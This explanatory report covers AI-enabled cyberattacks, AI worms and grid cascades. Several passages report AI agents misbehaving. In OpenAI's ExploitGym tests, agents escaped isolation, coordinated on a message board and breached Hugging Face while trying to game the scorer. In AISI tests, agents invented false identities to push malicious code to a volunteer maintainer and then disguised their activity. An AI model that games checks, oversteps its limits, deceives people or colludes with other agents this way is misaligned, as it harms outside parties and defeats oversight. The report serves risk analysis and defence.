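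A simple calculation suggests how much defenders might reduce an agent's chance of success. Suppose an agent can finish the 32 steps 60% of the time when nobody is watching, and a security team has a 5% chance of noticing it at each step and always removes it when it does. The agent would have about a 19% chance (0.95³²) of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed, so its overall success rate would fall to about 12%. The 5% is an invented figure, and a fast agent might finish before anyone reacted to an alarm.

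AISI's shorter tests, like its ranges, show that models are improving quickly. Each test sets a single problem, such as finding a weakness in one program. AISI uses the results to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, so the tests had become too easy to measure its ability properly.

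Tests on real products partly address the complaint that simulations are artificial. The security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware in which it had planted no weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Since Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, the labels are probably only a rough guide to difficulty. Finding a flaw in equipment is also a different skill from knowing what to do with the plant it controls.

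Most attackers don't have free use of the best models, because companies restrict access and watch for misuse. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, without those controls. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the best open-weight models performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. They also cost less. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro.

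If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match its April results between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. In July, GLM-5.2 fell well short of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, getting about as far as a closed model from November 2025.

### Agentic frameworks in the field

Attackers had begun using AI to carry out real intrusions before the present frameworks appeared. In September 2025, hackers used Claude for an espionage campaign in which people reportedly made only strategic decisions, such as choosing targets and approving the removal of data. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* calls this the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack, but adds that some researchers doubt it was as successful or autonomous as reported.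 In June 2026, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) about a suspected Chinese group whose agent mapped Asian technology firms and switched between tools on its own.

Agentic offensive frameworks, the subject of CISA's 30 November alert, have made this way of working much easier to copy. A developer released one of them, ARTEX, for free in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. ARTEX connects to outside AI models and contains none of its own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, the user names a target and a goal, planning agents divide the work, other agents carry it out, and another writes a report. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October because it was being abused, but other people already had copies.

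The FBI issued its own warning about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, energy, telecommunications and other sectors, and in some cases gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The FBI thinks ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. The most common models on the attackers' servers were cheap Chinese ones, mainly from DeepSeek, so the attackers didn't seem to need the strongest models.

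In October, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen copies of Cairn, another free agent framework, that criminals had accidentally left visible on the internet, and watched the agents work. One Chinese-speaking hacker had given the agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions. The agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into more than 100, at a cost of about $5,000 in AI use, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries a Reuters report. That is about $4 for each site tried and $50 for each one breached.

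Fagerland, who has nearly three decades of experience, was impressed by some of the agents' work. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they looked for related systems and eventually got in through one. He considers the campaign proof that commercial agents can carry out complex intrusions from start to finish. The victims describe limited harm. The tractor maker Deere said it had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the agents had broken into a standalone site with product support information. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

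The agents in this campaign typically needed around 23 hours for a successful break-in. That is much slower than the FBI's figure of three hours, which covers only some intrusions, probably the quickest. Even slow break-ins would suit an attacker who can run hundreds at once without supervising them. A defender would also have most of a day to notice, if someone is monitoring a product support site.

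### Attempts, breaches and stopped services

Reports about these campaigns often confuse attempts with breaches. In October, attackers used ARTEX to target customers of a backup service from ConnectWise, an IT software company. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attack had enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, describing the same FBI notice, wrote of attempted sign-ins to that many. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that the attackers had compromised, about a fourteenth as many, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

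iAfrica also gives both numbers for Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX against organisations in 14 countries. Set beside the Cairn campaign, the figures look like this:

| Campaign | Targets tried | Known breaches | Share breached | Services reported stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn, shopping and company websites | over 1,200 | over 100 | about 8% | none |
| ARTEX, ConnectWise customers | over 2,250 | at least 162 | about 7% | none |
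| ARTEX, Vapor Panda | over 200 | at least 9 | about 4% | none |

The percentages are rough because investigators may have missed breaches and the attackers chose their targets in different ways, but they are still high enough to worry about. An attacker who tried to enter the office networks of 100 electricity companies and succeeded as often as Vapor Panda would get into about four. It is unclear whether electricity companies are easier or harder to enter than Vapor Panda's targets.

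Most of the known harm from these frameworks is theft. Attackers took personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. South Korean police arrested seven people over the theft, mostly using ARTEX, of some 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations. Such a theft may badly harm a telephone company or a bank without interrupting calls or payments.

In at least one reported case, an AI-driven attack took European Commission systems offline, according to Infosecurity Magazine, though the Commission does not operate infrastructure such as power stations. Large outages also hit Microsoft email, online banking and American air traffic in November, just as the FBI issued its warning, and some people connected the two. An FBI spokesman said the warning was unrelated to the outages, according to Head Topics' *FBI Warns of Artex AI Tool Threatening US Infrastructure*,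 and the White House blamed updates to old computer systems.

CISA has not said whether any of the incidents it responded to at critical infrastructure organisations reached operational technology. It may have good reasons to withhold details of a break-in at a power company. On the public evidence, agents have got into many networks, but none is confirmed to have gone on to cut off electricity, telephone service or payments.

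### Attacks that nobody ordered

The Hugging Face break-in showed that an agent can also attack other people's systems because it is trying too hard to do a legitimate task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another such case, at AISI later in July 2026.

From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, using seven models with live internet access. In ten of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5, and Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova* attributes the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

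In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone questioned the code, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), all the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real-world harm.

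This matters for infrastructure because banks and power companies use a lot of public software, often inside products they buy from others. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it might have reached organisations unconnected with the test. One careful volunteer prevented that, but relying on one person is weak protection.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. AISI had turned off some safety filters to measure the limits of what the models could do. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they were forbidden to do there, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company that told its agent to stay off other people's systems might see less of this behaviour. But an employee asked to solve a puzzle would usually know not to invent false identities to trick a stranger, even without a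 written rule.

Pinsent Masons also notes that some commentators suspect incidents of this kind were stunts to show off developers' new tools. That suspicion is less convincing here, because AISI has no model to sell and the incident embarrassed it. Cyber Daily reports that AISI started its investigation within an hour of finding the unusual activity on 28 July. Although AISI's job is to watch such agents, they had by then been active on and off for up to three days.

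On 28 September, AISI reported similar behaviour in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, it carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The simulated attacks put nobody at risk, but they make it harder to dismiss what happened in July as a quirk of one model.

### How much has changed

The main argument for calm, made by CISA and by Microsoft about ARTEX, is that the techniques are old. If so, an organisation that had already dealt with its old weaknesses would be fairly well protected. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry malware in 2017, told the Financial Times that hackers mostly use AI for phishing, or tricking people into giving up their passwords. He sees little reason for an ordinary criminal to pay to find new software flaws when phishing gets them in for free.

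Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of a French telecoms group, tracked about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the attackers may have used AI tools, but Orange found no automated attack led by AI among the 2026 cases. Its head of research, Charl van der Walt, believes that AI exposes existing security problems.

Orange's totals haven't jumped much either. The number of cases grew by about 36% a year between 2020 and 2025. At the rate of the first nine months, 2026 would end with about 10,000 cases, 41% more than 2025. That is only slightly above the earlier trend, even though AI models became far better at hacking during the year.

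But Orange's count ends too early to be a good test of agentic frameworks. ARTEX came out in July, and intrusions using it surged in October, after the last month in the count. Orange was also counting extortion, which would leave out a spying campaign like Vapor Panda's. It can also be hard to tell from a victim's logs whether a person or an agent typed the commands, though Fagerland could tell because he was looking at the attacker's side. His findings are therefore compatible with Orange's, and the figures for the last three months of 2026 will be a much better test.

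CISA also says the frameworks increase the variety of routes attackers try, and a small water company can no longer assume that attackers are too busy to target it. Defenders also have less time to respond. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk, though Elastic has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells tools for responding faster.

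Lee's position is somewhere between the two camps. He thinks that talk of an all-powerful autonomous agent, such as the swarm Amodei thinks possible within six to twelve months, distracts from people who already use AI to attack. But he agrees with Amodei that people will die. He expects the deaths to come from attacks on OT, because skills that once belonged to intelligence services and armed forces are spreading to criminals, and because groups that have attacked power grids before can feed what they learned into a model. Lee is an expert with long experience of such attacks, but this is a forecast, and no public case yet shows an agent doing what he describes.

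Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, worries more about an accident. In 2017, Russia-linked malware called NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine's financial and energy infrastructure, spread to other countries and did about $10 billion of damage. Martin's reasonable worst case is a faster version of that, in which a partly automated attack escapes its makers' control and breaks into weak systems around the world. He imagines hospitals turning away ambulances and shops unable to take payments. An attack that kept spreading could cause this even if nobody behind it understood how industrial equipment works.

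## How many agents spread, coordinate or fail together

Martin's accident requires an attack that keeps spreading after its makers lose control. NotPetya spread this way without any AI, but a large population of AI agents could carry such an attack further. Agents could also cause trouble without an infection. They may cooperate on something nobody asked for, and those that share a model may all make the same mistake at the same time. These effects need separate estimates because a measure that stops an infection may do nothing about a shared mistake.

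### When an infection grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists use the letter R for the average number of people each infected person infects. For computers, R is the average number of other systems each compromised system compromises. An outbreak tends to grow only if R is above 1. At R = 3, one machine leads to three others, those three lead to nine more, and the tenth round alone adds about 59,000. At R = 0.9, each round is smaller than the last on average, and an outbreak that starts with one machine reaches about ten in total before it stops.

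Diversity can push R below that threshold. Suppose a compromised machine reaches three others and can take over any that have a particular weakness. If only 30% of the machines it reaches have that weakness, R falls from 3 to 0.9 (3 × 0.3). Repairs have the same effect, whether owners fix the weakness in advance or clean an infected machine before it infects others.

But an average can hide large differences between companies. Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 999 have no connection an intruder could use to reach anyone else. The last one sells software that updates itself on 5,000 customers' machines. The average company leads to five further systems, yet an intruder who starts at a random company has a 99.9% chance of getting no further, while one who chooses the supplier may reach all 5,000 customers at once. Susceptibility can be just as uneven. An attack that dies out between companies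 may still spread widely within one company where every laptop has the same software.

R also doesn't measure how fast an infection spreads. If the number of infected devices doubles every three days, it takes about two months to grow from one device to two million, which gives defenders time to do a great deal. If it doubles every ten minutes, the same growth takes three and a half hours.

A worm is malicious software that spreads between machines by itself. An ordinary worm can break into them only by a fixed set of methods. If a worm used AI to work out how to enter unfamiliar machines, more of the machines it contacted would be susceptible. In the example above, raising the susceptible share from 30% to 40% would lift R from 0.9 to 1.2, so a modest gain in adaptability could turn a dying outbreak into a growing one.

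### Text that copies itself from agent to agent

Text can spread between AI agents like an infection. If a prompt injection includes an instruction to copy the whole injection into the messages an agent sends, the next agent to read those messages receives the same instruction.

Researchers first used 2024 models to show that malicious instructions can spread from one AI agent to another. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a worm called Morris II, named after one that disrupted the early internet in 1988, and tested it on email assistants. An assistant that read a poisoned email copied the instructions into its reply, and the recipient's assistant could then do the same. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari tried a similar attack on groups of agents that divide a job between them. They found that a more capable model was not necessarily safer, because once infected it carried out the malicious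 instructions more competently.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs, and put one doctored image into the memory of a single agent. The image reached nearly all of them in about 30 rounds of chat. In their analysis, the infection dies out if agents recover quickly enough relative to the rate at which they pass it on, a threshold much like R = 1. But a million agents that chat at random are far better connected than the agents in most companies, and developers have since trained models to resist injected orders. The 2024 results show that the mechanism works, but they don't give a useful value of R for a bank in 2026.

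### Worms that use a model

In June 2026, researchers presented a cheap prototype worm that used an AI model to spread between devices without human guidance. Page (2026) explains in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that AI made decisions that human hackers traditionally make. Mogensen (2026) reports in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* that its makers hope the prototype will help people prepare for such malware.

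AI can also help people build a worm that needs no AI once it is running. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that researchers at the company Calif built such a worm with AI's help. It could take over accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts, without victims having to click on anything. Diversity gives little protection here, because the users all have the same app.

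Models have become better at copying themselves. AISI tested seven leading models with an earlier benchmark called RepliBench and found that the models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. In May 2026 the research group Palisade reported an 81% success rate in its own replication test, according to the website Live in the Future. Palisade had told the agents to replicate and given them targets that had a known weakness and could run a model, whereas a real worm would have to find such machines itself.

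In October 2026, Anthropic examined whether an AI worm could run on the devices it infects, without a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, spread the worm to all eight in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. The researchers had left a maintenance connection open on every device, so getting in took little skill. GLM-5.2 was also far too big to run on the devices, so it stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each of them. None of the other models Anthropic tried could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

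In another test, the researchers split a medium-sized model across 15 off-brand TV boxes that cost about $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, a 300-word message of around 400 tokens would take about 17 minutes. Anthropic has therefore shown some parts of an AI worm, but not a small model that spreads by itself across household gadgets.

AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that the company thinks small models may be only months from being able to spread this way. The researchers based their estimate of the possible spread, which they called rough, on Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked, remotely controlled devices) that held more than two million devices at its peak, mostly TV boxes. They expected such a worm to take days to make each copy of itself. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University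 of Illinois pointed out that nobody had independently verified the work.

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, also expects self-replicating models to appear, but he doubts that they will look like Anthropic's. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he suggests that a real AI botnet would put a small coordination tool on each device and take instructions from elsewhere in the network. Older botnets already ran on many kinds of device, but a person had to adapt the malware to each new kind. Bailey thinks AI may take over that work, which would make existing kinds of attack easier rather than create new ones. If he is right, having a mix of devices will protect networks less than it used to, because attackers will need almost no extra effort to target each new kind.

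### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of coordination among agents. OpenAI and outside investigators have published long accounts of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the work of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI.

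OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to use a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI said it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work without contact with the others or the public internet.

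That isolation failed. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used, and agents that received one often began looking for a way to cheat. They found that they could leave notes for each other in a shared internal service, and later reached the internet through it. Roughly 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running code on 41 of its production machines and downloading four private code repositories.

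METR concluded that the agents were mainly after information about ExploitGym's automatic scorer, rather than the answers to their tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, although OpenAI had never put such a check in place. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find records of other test runs that would reveal how the check worked.

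The agents cooperated in fairly elaborate ways. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and others passed parts of the work further down. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other. Some recruited agents that had little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but might help the rest. The agents still had conflicts and duplicated work, and by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

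Sharing also raises each agent's odds of benefiting from a rare discovery. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a working password. If they work alone, probably only one or two will get a password. If they share what they find, there is about a 70% chance that all 1,200 will have one. Something similar happened on 10 July, when one agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board for the others.

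Agents on the board also passed on instructions that had no attacker behind them. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the main coordinator. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. These agents had similar problems and good reason to want help, so the figure probably overstates how easily a message would recruit an agent processing a bank's invoices.

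The writer Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute over how to interpret the agents' behavior. Some people see the beginnings of a machine society, with institutions and self-sacrifice. Others see an ordinary security failure, as Guerrero-Saade did when he called it negligence. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then divided up the work. Their training may partly explain that. OpenAI says it trained the research agents while an earlier message board was in use, so they may have learned to look for one.

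METR's evidence has limits too. The investigators had around 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the research model themselves, and their work did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems filled a little-used German programmers' wiki with about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. Researchers then found at least ten more websites that such agents had used to communicate.

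A smaller event just before the attack may be the most relevant to infrastructure operators. Late on 4 July, agents in an earlier round of tests accidentally caused an outage of OpenAI's shared internal service by using it too heavily. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged odd activity on 27 June, and staff had connected it with an improvised message board but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline the same day, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. It did not detect the activity that led it to the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, six days after the last successful intrusion there.

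### One fault in many copies

Agents can also fail together without exchanging messages. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of failing each day. If their failures are independent, ten or more will fail on the same day roughly once in 36,000 years. If they all fail from one shared cause, all 100 fail together on an average of one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. Both cases average one failure a day, so an operator who tracks only the average can't tell the two cases apart.

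Even if the shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each agent's failures, all 100 will fail together on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years. That is around 13,000 times as often as ten or more would fail by coincidence.

Common-mode failure also weakens backups and checks. If one agent approves a wrong payment 1% of the time and a second, independent agent misses 1% of such errors, a wrong payment gets through once in 10,000. If both agents run the same model and misread an invoice in the same way, it could get through once in 100. Failover, the automatic transfer of work from a failed component to those still running, has a similar weakness, because a backup that runs the same model on the same bad data will probably fail too.

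The errors of real models are partly correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options, they would match by chance about 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. So buying from two suppliers protects an operator if one supplier's service goes down, but may help much less in cases that are hard for both models. The study used test questions, though, so an operator would need to repeat it with its own forecasts or alarms.

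The Hugging Face agents also had a common-mode failure. Many expected the same non-existent check, partly because they had read the same research paper about the test. Agents that arrived later then picked up plans based on that error from the message board. In a real incident, investigators may struggle to tell how much of the damage came from a shared flaw and how much from communication between agents.

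### Interacting agents on an electricity grid

Problems can arise even when every agent does its own job properly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, examines emergent behaviour, which comes from the way components interact and which nobody could deduce from any one of them. One of the paper's two scenarios is a smart grid with AI agents at several levels, some of which trade electricity, and it contains four patterns of emergent behaviour.

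The first is herding, in which many agents make the same move at once. Suppose agents manage 100,000 home batteries that each draw 5 kilowatts while charging. The batteries draw 100 megawatts in total if a fifth of them charge at any one time, but 500 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces, if all the agents choose the same cheap hour. Each agent saves its owner money, but together they cause a sudden peak in demand on the grid.

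In tacit collusion, trading agents keep prices high without agreeing to. An agent may learn from experience that when it cuts its price, its rivals cut theirs and they all earn less. Electricity customers then pay more, even though their supply is not interrupted.

Agents of different kinds can also produce chaotic swings in a market as they react to one another. A mixed population is harder to infect and less likely to share a blind spot, but it may be harder to predict.

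The last pattern is emergent communication, in which agents develop signals to each other that their designers did not plan. It has gained the most support since Darius and colleagues published their study in December 2025, because OpenAI's agents did much the same thing five months later, although in a software test rather than while running a grid.

Very little of this account is empirical. The three researchers call their method exploratory, and they built the scenarios from recent work on intelligent systems rather than by observing a working grid. They write in the introduction that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-driven grid could cause a widespread blackout, but they offer this as an example of a systemic risk and give no probability. The scenarios are useful as a list of things to test. A grid operator could, for instance, run thousands of battery agents in a simulator to see whether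 they all start charging at once.

### Amodei's warning of an internet-wide botnet

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei extrapolated from the Hugging Face attack. He worried that a similar swarm of agents might be able to seize the entire internet within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) by building a persistent botnet, and that the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

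Amodei was describing what a swarm might be able to do, not predicting that one will do it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* reports that he had in mind agents more capable than OpenAI's, with a similar tendency to pursue goals that nobody gave them. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports his view that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Critics have often dismissed such warnings as advertising because Anthropic sells AI models, but calling for the whole industry to slow down is an unusual way to promote a product.

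Many security experts were unconvinced. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University points out that the internet consists of many separate networks, with millions of routers from different makers running different operating systems. Its designers built it to survive the loss of any part. An attack might spread quickly among one maker's routers, but its R would fall when it reached another maker's, because it would run out of routers it could infect. This seems a strong objection to the word "entire", but it is weaker against a swarm that can study each new kind of router it meets. No test has shown agents doing that across anything like the variety of the real internet.

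Computing power is another obstacle. A traditional botnet costs its owner very little once it is running, but a swarm has to run AI models constantly. John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News that agents would somehow have to obtain advanced chips, which are scarce and subject to export controls. Anthropic's TV boxes suggest how hard it would be to manage without them. If someone could hijack two million such boxes and join them in groups of 15, they would have about 133,000 copies of a medium-sized model, each writing around 25,000 words a day. The total output would be large, but each copy would be very slow at work that takes a fast model thousands of steps.

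Stealing time on powerful computers would be quicker. METR found that OpenAI's agents had used an already compromised cloud environment belonging to another company's customer. The agents used it to reach the internet more easily and did not run copies of themselves there, but the case shows that agents can use strangers' computers.

A company that runs a model can also switch it off. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that commercial models give defenders a chokepoint, while attackers who choose open models have to find and pay for their own computers. (He is not the Robert Lee who runs Dragos.) Older botnets faced neither restraint. But a provider can only cut off activity it notices, and OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack after it was over. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, which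 is more reassuring about ordinary customers than about models in a developer's own laboratory.

Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched and complained that such predictions skip the steps between the concept and reality. The published quotations from Amodei's essay support that complaint, because they do not explain how the swarm would spread, where it would run or how it would survive attempts to remove it.

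The best reply to the sceptics is that an attack need not cover the whole internet to be a disaster, as Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that a swarm would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Using different routers gives networks little protection if they all run the same accounting program or security tool. Madduluri thinks persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage.

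Agents have already tried a route of this kind. According to Franzen, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a public library of ready-made code for programmers, in May 2026, and researchers linked them to hundreds of malicious packages there. But programmers still have to install an uploaded package, and someone may spot and remove it first.

### Mirai and NotPetya

Two earlier attacks give some idea of the possible scale. In 2016, attackers used Mirai, a botnet of home routers, internet-connected cameras and similar devices, to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic. This also overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped computers look up the addresses of websites, and Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter went offline for many users in the United States and parts of Europe. The hijacked devices were weak and varied, but the attack disrupted many websites because they all depended on Dyn.

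The NotPetya malware began spreading from a software supplier in 2017, when its makers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. Once inside a company, it spread between Windows computers by itself, using stolen passwords and a flaw for which Microsoft had already released a fix, and made their data unusable. It reached other countries through the networks of multinationals with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Within such companies, each infected computer could infect many others because most of the computers ran the same system and trusted the same administrators.

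Both attacks went well beyond their original targets, but neither came close to taking over the internet. Mirai is closer to the persistent botnet in Amodei's warning, since its controllers could use the same devices for repeated attacks. Even so, Engadget reported that Sony put its own lost revenue at only about $2.7 million, a figure that excludes everyone else's losses. Internet providers helped contain Mirai by telling customers that their devices were infected and restricting their connections, which lowered R without anyone having to find the attackers.

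NotPetya is closer to Amodei's damage figure, but it caused about $10 billion of damage, a twentieth of $200 billion. Formosa Deportiva's *What are self-replicating AI worms, and why is Anthropic worried about them?* puts the combined cost of several destructive worms, including NotPetya and WannaCry, at tens of billions of dollars. A swarm that entered through several large suppliers at once might do much more harm than any of these worms. But NotPetya did its damage by making computers unusable, and a swarm that did the same to the machines it ran on would destroy its own botnet.

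## How a disturbance spreads through an electricity grid

NotPetya spread from computer to computer. A disturbance on an electricity grid can also spread through the power lines, crossing a region in seconds without touching a computer network. How far it spreads depends on physics, automatic safety devices and how much spare capacity the operators have kept.

### Frequency, inertia and voltage

Power lines store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce what customers use from one second to the next. Grids carry alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America, and the generators in large power stations spin in step with it. When customers use more power than the stations produce, the difference comes from the generators' kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. The frequency rises when customers use less.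 It is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so the loss of a power station in Spain lowers the frequency in Poland within seconds.

A grid's inertia is its resistance to such changes, and it comes mainly from the kinetic energy of those heavy spinning machines. Just after a sudden loss of supply, this formula gives the speed at which frequency begins to fall:

initial rate of frequency change = (lost power × nominal frequency) / (2 × stored kinetic energy)

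A grid's nominal frequency is its normal operating frequency, either 50 or 60 Hz. Suppose a 50 Hz grid is supplying 50 gigawatts (GW) when a fault disconnects 2 GW of power stations. If the remaining machines hold 200 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s) of kinetic energy, frequency starts to fall by (2 GW × 50 Hz) / (2 × 200 GW·s) = 0.25 Hz per second. If they hold only 100 GW·s, it starts to fall by 0.5 Hz per second.

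The formula contains a 2 because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a machine that slows by 1% loses about 2% of its energy. In the grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds, a 1% slowdown is 0.5 Hz and releases 4 gigawatt-seconds, enough to cover the missing 2 GW for two seconds. The formula doesn't include the grid's total demand of 50 GW.

The fall slows as reserves start to respond. If they make up the shortfall steadily over four seconds, the average shortfall during that time is half of the original 2 GW. Frequency then drops by about 0.5 Hz with 200 gigawatt-seconds stored, and by about 1 Hz with 100. A 1 Hz drop from the normal 50 Hz would reach the level at which automatic load shedding begins in continental Europe. If batteries shorten the response to two seconds, frequency on the grid with less inertia also drops by only about 0.5 Hz.

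Load shedding cuts off some customers early, for example a tenth of them, to prevent a worse shortage that could cut off the rest. Running too slowly can damage generators, so their safety devices eventually disconnect them, which removes more supply and makes frequency fall faster.

Solar panels and batteries have no spinning generator. They connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current, and most modern wind turbines connect through similar electronics. When these sources replace coal and gas stations, the grid has less stored energy to draw on and its reserves must act faster, unless engineers program the electronics to imitate inertia.

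Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through equipment, varies more from place to place than frequency does. It tends to fall in areas that draw a lot of power over long lines and to rise when lines carry little. A voltage problem can therefore black out a city even when the grid has enough power stations and its frequency is exactly 50 Hz.

### Relays and the loss of a line

A protective relay measures conditions such as current and voltage, and opens a circuit breaker when the readings suggest danger to equipment or people nearby. This disconnects a line or generator, which engineers then say has tripped. The relay acts in a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to approve the decision, and it usually has no information about the state of the wider grid.

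Because relays can disconnect equipment at any moment, operators follow a rule that the grid must survive the loss of any one major element, such as a line, a transformer or a large generator. For example, suppose three identical lines carry 1,800 MW into a city, with 600 MW on each, and each can safely carry 1,000 MW. If a falling tree takes out one line, the other two carry 900 MW each, and the city keeps its full supply.

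But the city is no longer safe under the rule, because if another line trips, all 1,800 MW will flow through the last one, which will overload and trip as well. So after losing the first line, the operators have to cut the flow to 1,000 MW, perhaps by starting power stations inside the city, and they typically have about half an hour to do it. The rule protects the city only if the operators know that the first line has tripped.

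On a real grid, electricity usually has several routes between power stations and customers. It spreads over all of them, with more flowing on paths with less resistance, and operators can't simply steer it away from a busy line. When a big line trips, its load moves to smaller lines nearby. These heat up, stretch and sag, and may touch a tree and trip too. Each trip leaves fewer lines to carry the same load, so a cascade often starts slowly and then speeds up.

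The rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one element works well when failures are independent and operators have time to adjust between them. It protects much less against a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several elements, or against an attacker who disables several at once.

### The 2003 blackout and the alarms that failed

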